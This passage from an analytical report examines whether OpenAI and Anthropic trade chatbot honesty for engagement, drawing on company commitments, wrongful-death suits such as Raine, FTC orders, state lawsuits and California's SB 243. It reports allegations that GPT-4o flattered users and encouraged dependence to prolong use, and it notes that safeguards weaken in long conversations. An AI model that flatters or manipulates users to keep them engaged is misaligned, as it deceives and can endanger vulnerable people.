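| Commitment | What the company says | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post on what it optimises ChatGPT for, August 2025 | Less time in the product is often a sign of success, and return visits are a sign of usefulness | Rewarding return visits |
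| OpenAI's advertising principles, January 2026 | "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" | Return visits, win rates, ratings and clicks |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | ChatGPT should be "a firm sounding board" and should not encourage emotional reliance | Which measures staff use to choose models |
| Anthropic's refusal of ads, February 2026 | No sponsored links, and no advertiser influence on Claude's answers | Retention of subscribers |
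| Anthropic's constitution | Claude should be genuinely helpful, and should not flatter people or try to maximise engagement | Which measures staff use to choose models |

A promise about time spent is narrower than it may seem. Total time is the product of three numbers:

total time = users × active days per user × minutes per active day.

Suppose the average person uses ChatGPT for 12 minutes on each of ten days a month. If an update brings her back on an eleventh day, her total time rises from 120 to 132 minutes without any conversation getting longer. OpenAI could choose that update for its return rate and still truthfully say it had not optimised for time spent. The April 2025 update did well on return rate. The promise not to optimise for time spent also allows training on users' choices between two answers, which can reward flattery without affecting how long anyone stays.

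The word "optimize" is also ambiguous. Not optimizing for time spent could mean that OpenAI does not use it as a reward in training, does not use it to choose between versions, or merely does not set it as a target for any team. The strictest reading would rule out all three uses. OpenAI would have to publish its release criteria for outsiders to know which reading it follows.

OpenAI has also given its promise about time spent less prominence since January. When it began testing ads in February, it published a post restating its principles under the same headings, but under "Long-term value" it replaced the sentence about time spent with text about making ads more relevant. The post ends with a list of things that "will always remain true", which includes independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users, but not time spent. The post doesn't mention the promise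 anywhere else, though OpenAI has not withdrawn it and says the test puts its earlier principles into practice.

In the same January principle, OpenAI says it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. Brockman's memo is technically consistent with this, since revenue can be the most important business measure and still rank below trust. But the memo makes that ranking harder to maintain, because staff can see every week whether revenue has grown, while trust changes more slowly and is harder to measure.

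OpenAI promises that answers depend only on "what's most helpful to you," but it would also need to define helpfulness. The promise is valuable because it protects people from advertisers' influence on their answers. Under it, though, OpenAI could still judge helpfulness partly by which answers users prefer.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution deal with sycophancy more directly, because they tell the model how to behave. But they govern the model's answers, so staff can still choose between two acceptable models based on which retains more users. The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update.

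Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. The balancing duty gives directors legal cover to accept lower retention for the sake of honesty, but it does not oblige them to do so in any particular case, because the decision is left to their judgement.

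Companies can also reverse these commitments. Altman called advertising a "last resort" less than two years before ChatGPT had ads. Anthropic says it will be transparent about its reasons if it ever needs to revisit its own refusal to run ads, so its commitment leaves room for a reversal.

After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI pledged to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good. This commitment would do the most to limit sycophancy, and it predates all the promises about advertising. It applies whether the good results are in time spent, daily return, win rate or revenue.

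## Lawsuits and official inquiries

Courts and regulators can make a company hand over records it would not otherwise publish, such as test results, staff messages and release decisions. But a lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which one side sets out what it hopes to prove. The sides then exchange evidence, in what is called discovery, before a judge or jury decides which claims are true. The main US cases about chatbots and engagement are still at an early stage, so most of the claims in them about companies' motives are allegations.

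### The Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. He had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about his distress. In the *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed that October, the Raines claim among other things that GPT-4o was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn people about its dangers.

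The Raines allege that OpenAI built GPT-4o to make users dependent and to lengthen their sessions. They point to its default-on memory, human-like expressions of empathy, sycophantic answers and repeated invitations to keep talking. They also allege that OpenAI twice loosened its rules on self-harm to increase engagement. In May 2024, OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse requests about self-harm with one to give users room to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

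OpenAI published these rules, but their wording does not establish the company's motive. A company might also keep a distressed person talking because a flat refusal could leave them without help. The Raines say that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 in April. That increase fits their account, but a worsening crisis could also have caused it, as in the studies of heavy users.

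The family also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing the update it released on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam died. Altman's remark that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic is more relevant, because it also covered the late-March version.

Another of OpenAI's admissions helps the Raine family's case more. On the day the Raines sued, the company wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. If so, anything that prolongs a conversation can expose the user to weaker safeguards, whatever its purpose. The Raines also cite OpenAI's test results. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in a later test with longer conversations. The later test may also have used harder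 requests, so length may not explain the whole drop.

The amended complaint accuses OpenAI of intentional misconduct, where the original alleged reckless indifference, so the company's motive now matters legally. According to TIME (2025), the family must prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them, and success could raise the damages. Their claims about OpenAI's decisions are made on "information and belief", meaning that they believe the claims but lack first-hand knowledge. They have also sued up to ten employees whose names they do not yet know. As evidence that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for engagement, they cite its public statements and Adam's conversations, but no internal test of whether flattery kept people talking.

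OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said he had shown risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. These arguments address what caused the death and who was responsible, but they don't explain why OpenAI designed GPT-4o as it did.

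### From one case to dozens

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Four concerned the deaths of people aged 17 to 48, and three concerned psychological harm to people who survived. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one suit in which the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after the upgrade to GPT-4o. Much like the Raines, the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI used memory, displays of empathy and sycophancy to keep people engaged.

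In February 2026, California's courts combined these cases with Raine as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. One San Francisco judge now oversees pretrial work, so many families could use the same internal records. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The litigation could last for years. In August, the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side.

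Similar cases are proceeding in federal court. In April 2026, a judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge decided only whether the case should wait for the related state cases. In early December, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). That ruling shows that courts can make a company's records public, but these records are one user's chats and contain no retention figures.

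The table separates what people have alleged, what OpenAI has admitted and what a court has found.

| Statement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI designed GPT-4o's memory and sycophancy to prolong use | Alleged |
| OpenAI loosened its self-harm rules to protect engagement | Alleged, though the changes in wording are public |
| ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times | Asserted by OpenAI in its defence |
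| Safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Admitted by OpenAI |
| OpenAI released the April 2025 update without a test for sycophancy, because users responded well | Admitted by OpenAI, outside court |
| The California cases share questions of law and fact | Found by a court |

No court has yet published a finding on whether OpenAI traded safety or honesty for engagement.

### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

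The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can order companies to answer questions even when it does not suspect a particular violation. In September 2025, it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC was particularly interested in how companion chatbots affect children, but it defined a companion broadly enough to include a general assistant that offers emotional support, advice or entertainment.

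The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* requires each company to explain how it makes money from its chatbot and to describe any link it has drawn between that income and measures of use. The company must also produce its plans for making chats longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors, and list the features that have had this effect or are likely to.

The FTC also wants monthly figures for daily and monthly active users, broken down by age. For time spent, it asks for the median, the 75th percentile and the 95th percentile. The 95th percentile matters because an average can hide a small group of very heavy users. If the median user spends ten minutes a day with a chatbot and the 95th percentile is three hours, one user in 20 spends at least 18 times as long as the median.

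Another question covers all research on how a chatbot affects engagement or causes harm, and the FTC's definition of research includes A/B tests. None of the questions mentions sycophancy, but a company that had compared a flattering version with a franker one and measured how often people came back would have to disclose the result. It would also have to disclose concerns that employees had raised about harm and the job titles of those who approved each version.

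An official must swear to a company's answers to the FTC, which makes them stronger evidence than a blog post. But the public may see little of them, because the FTC reports confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymously. The FTC can also take years to report. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024.

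### The states' letter and lawsuits

In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test models for such outputs before release, notify users exposed to harmful ones, and let independent auditors publish their findings without company approval. They gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to respond.

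The letter had no legal force of its own, but the attorneys general warned that such outputs might break existing state laws. A company that received it can no longer say that nobody had alerted it to the danger, as a company that released a flattering model in 2024 could.

The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and eight more states sued on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not the results of eight independent investigations.

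These suits differ from the families' cases because a state can try to show that a company's public statements contradicted its records, without having to tie a chatbot to one person's death. That could make companies' written promises more important. For example, if OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent, a state could ask for the criteria the company's staff used to choose between models.

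### What California's chatbot law covers

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first US laws on companion chatbots. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant that people also confide in may therefore fall under the law.

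Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must maintain and publish a protocol, including referrals to crisis services, for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. When they know a user is a minor, they must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and, at least every three hours of continuous use, remind the user to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year on their crisis referrals. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

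As enacted, SB 243 does not restrict training on ratings, choices or return visits. An earlier version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The break reminder comes closest to addressing engagement, but a teenager who talked to a chatbot for two hours after school and two more at night might never see one. A chatbot could also praise the candle-maker's subscriber figure every day and still comply with the law.

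### The missing records

In August 2025, Georgetown Law listed questions for AI companies. Several of them point to records that could show whether a company knowingly accepted sycophancy in order to grow.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| A/B tests of sycophantic against less sycophantic behaviour | How flattery affected retention, time spent and paid subscriptions |
| Approvals for each release | Who knew about the results, and what they decided |
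| Staff performance measures and executives' pay | Whether growth earned rewards, and whether sycophancy counted against anyone |
| Audits of training data | Whether training rewarded agreement with users |
| Studies of memory length | Whether longer memory increased both sycophancy and subscriptions |

The A/B tests would be the most informative evidence, but only alongside the release approvals. Suppose a test showed that the more flattering version kept 1% more users. Executives who released that version because of the result knowingly chose growth, while executives who saw the result and released the franker version gave up users for honesty. A test that found no difference would undermine the theory that flattery keeps users. If no such test exists, a deliberate trade of honesty for growth would be hard to prove. Even a good record would leave doubt if the versions also differed in other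 ways, as they did in April 2025.

### Whether liability changes the incentive

Lawsuits make severe harm expensive. Suppose a more flattering update would earn a company $60 million a year but lead to ten more serious injuries or deaths, which cost an average of $10 million each in damages and settlements. The company would lose $40 million, so it should drop the update even if it cares only about money.

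The company may have a cheaper option, though. If a system that detects users in crisis costs $5 million a year and prevents nine of the ten cases, the company pays $15 million in all and keeps $45 million of the gain. The company then has no financial reason to make the chatbot less flattering in ordinary conversations. Such a system would still be valuable because it would save lives.

Mild flattery rarely leads to a lawsuit. If a million users each lost $100 by following advice that was too encouraging, the total harm would again be $100 million, but few would sue over $100 or could prove that the chatbot caused the loss. Even the candle-maker, who might lose a year's salary, would have a weak case, because US product liability law generally covers injury and property damage, not purely financial losses, and because she made the final decision herself.

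Liability could still affect everyday flattery in two ways. First, if the same training produces both dangerous and mild validation, and crisis detection misses too many cases, changing the training may be the cheapest way to prevent severe harm. The Raines' claim that sycophancy is itself a design defect would push companies to make that change if it succeeded. Second, state consumer protection suits can combine small harms to many users, who each have little reason to sue on their own.

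The threat of lawsuits may also discourage companies from measuring sycophancy. If a test showed that flattery increases retention, the result would be valuable evidence for a plaintiff, so a cautious lawyer might advise against running the test. A legal duty to test models for sycophancy before release would remove the advantage of not testing. The attorneys general asked for such tests in their letter, but SB 243 does not require them.
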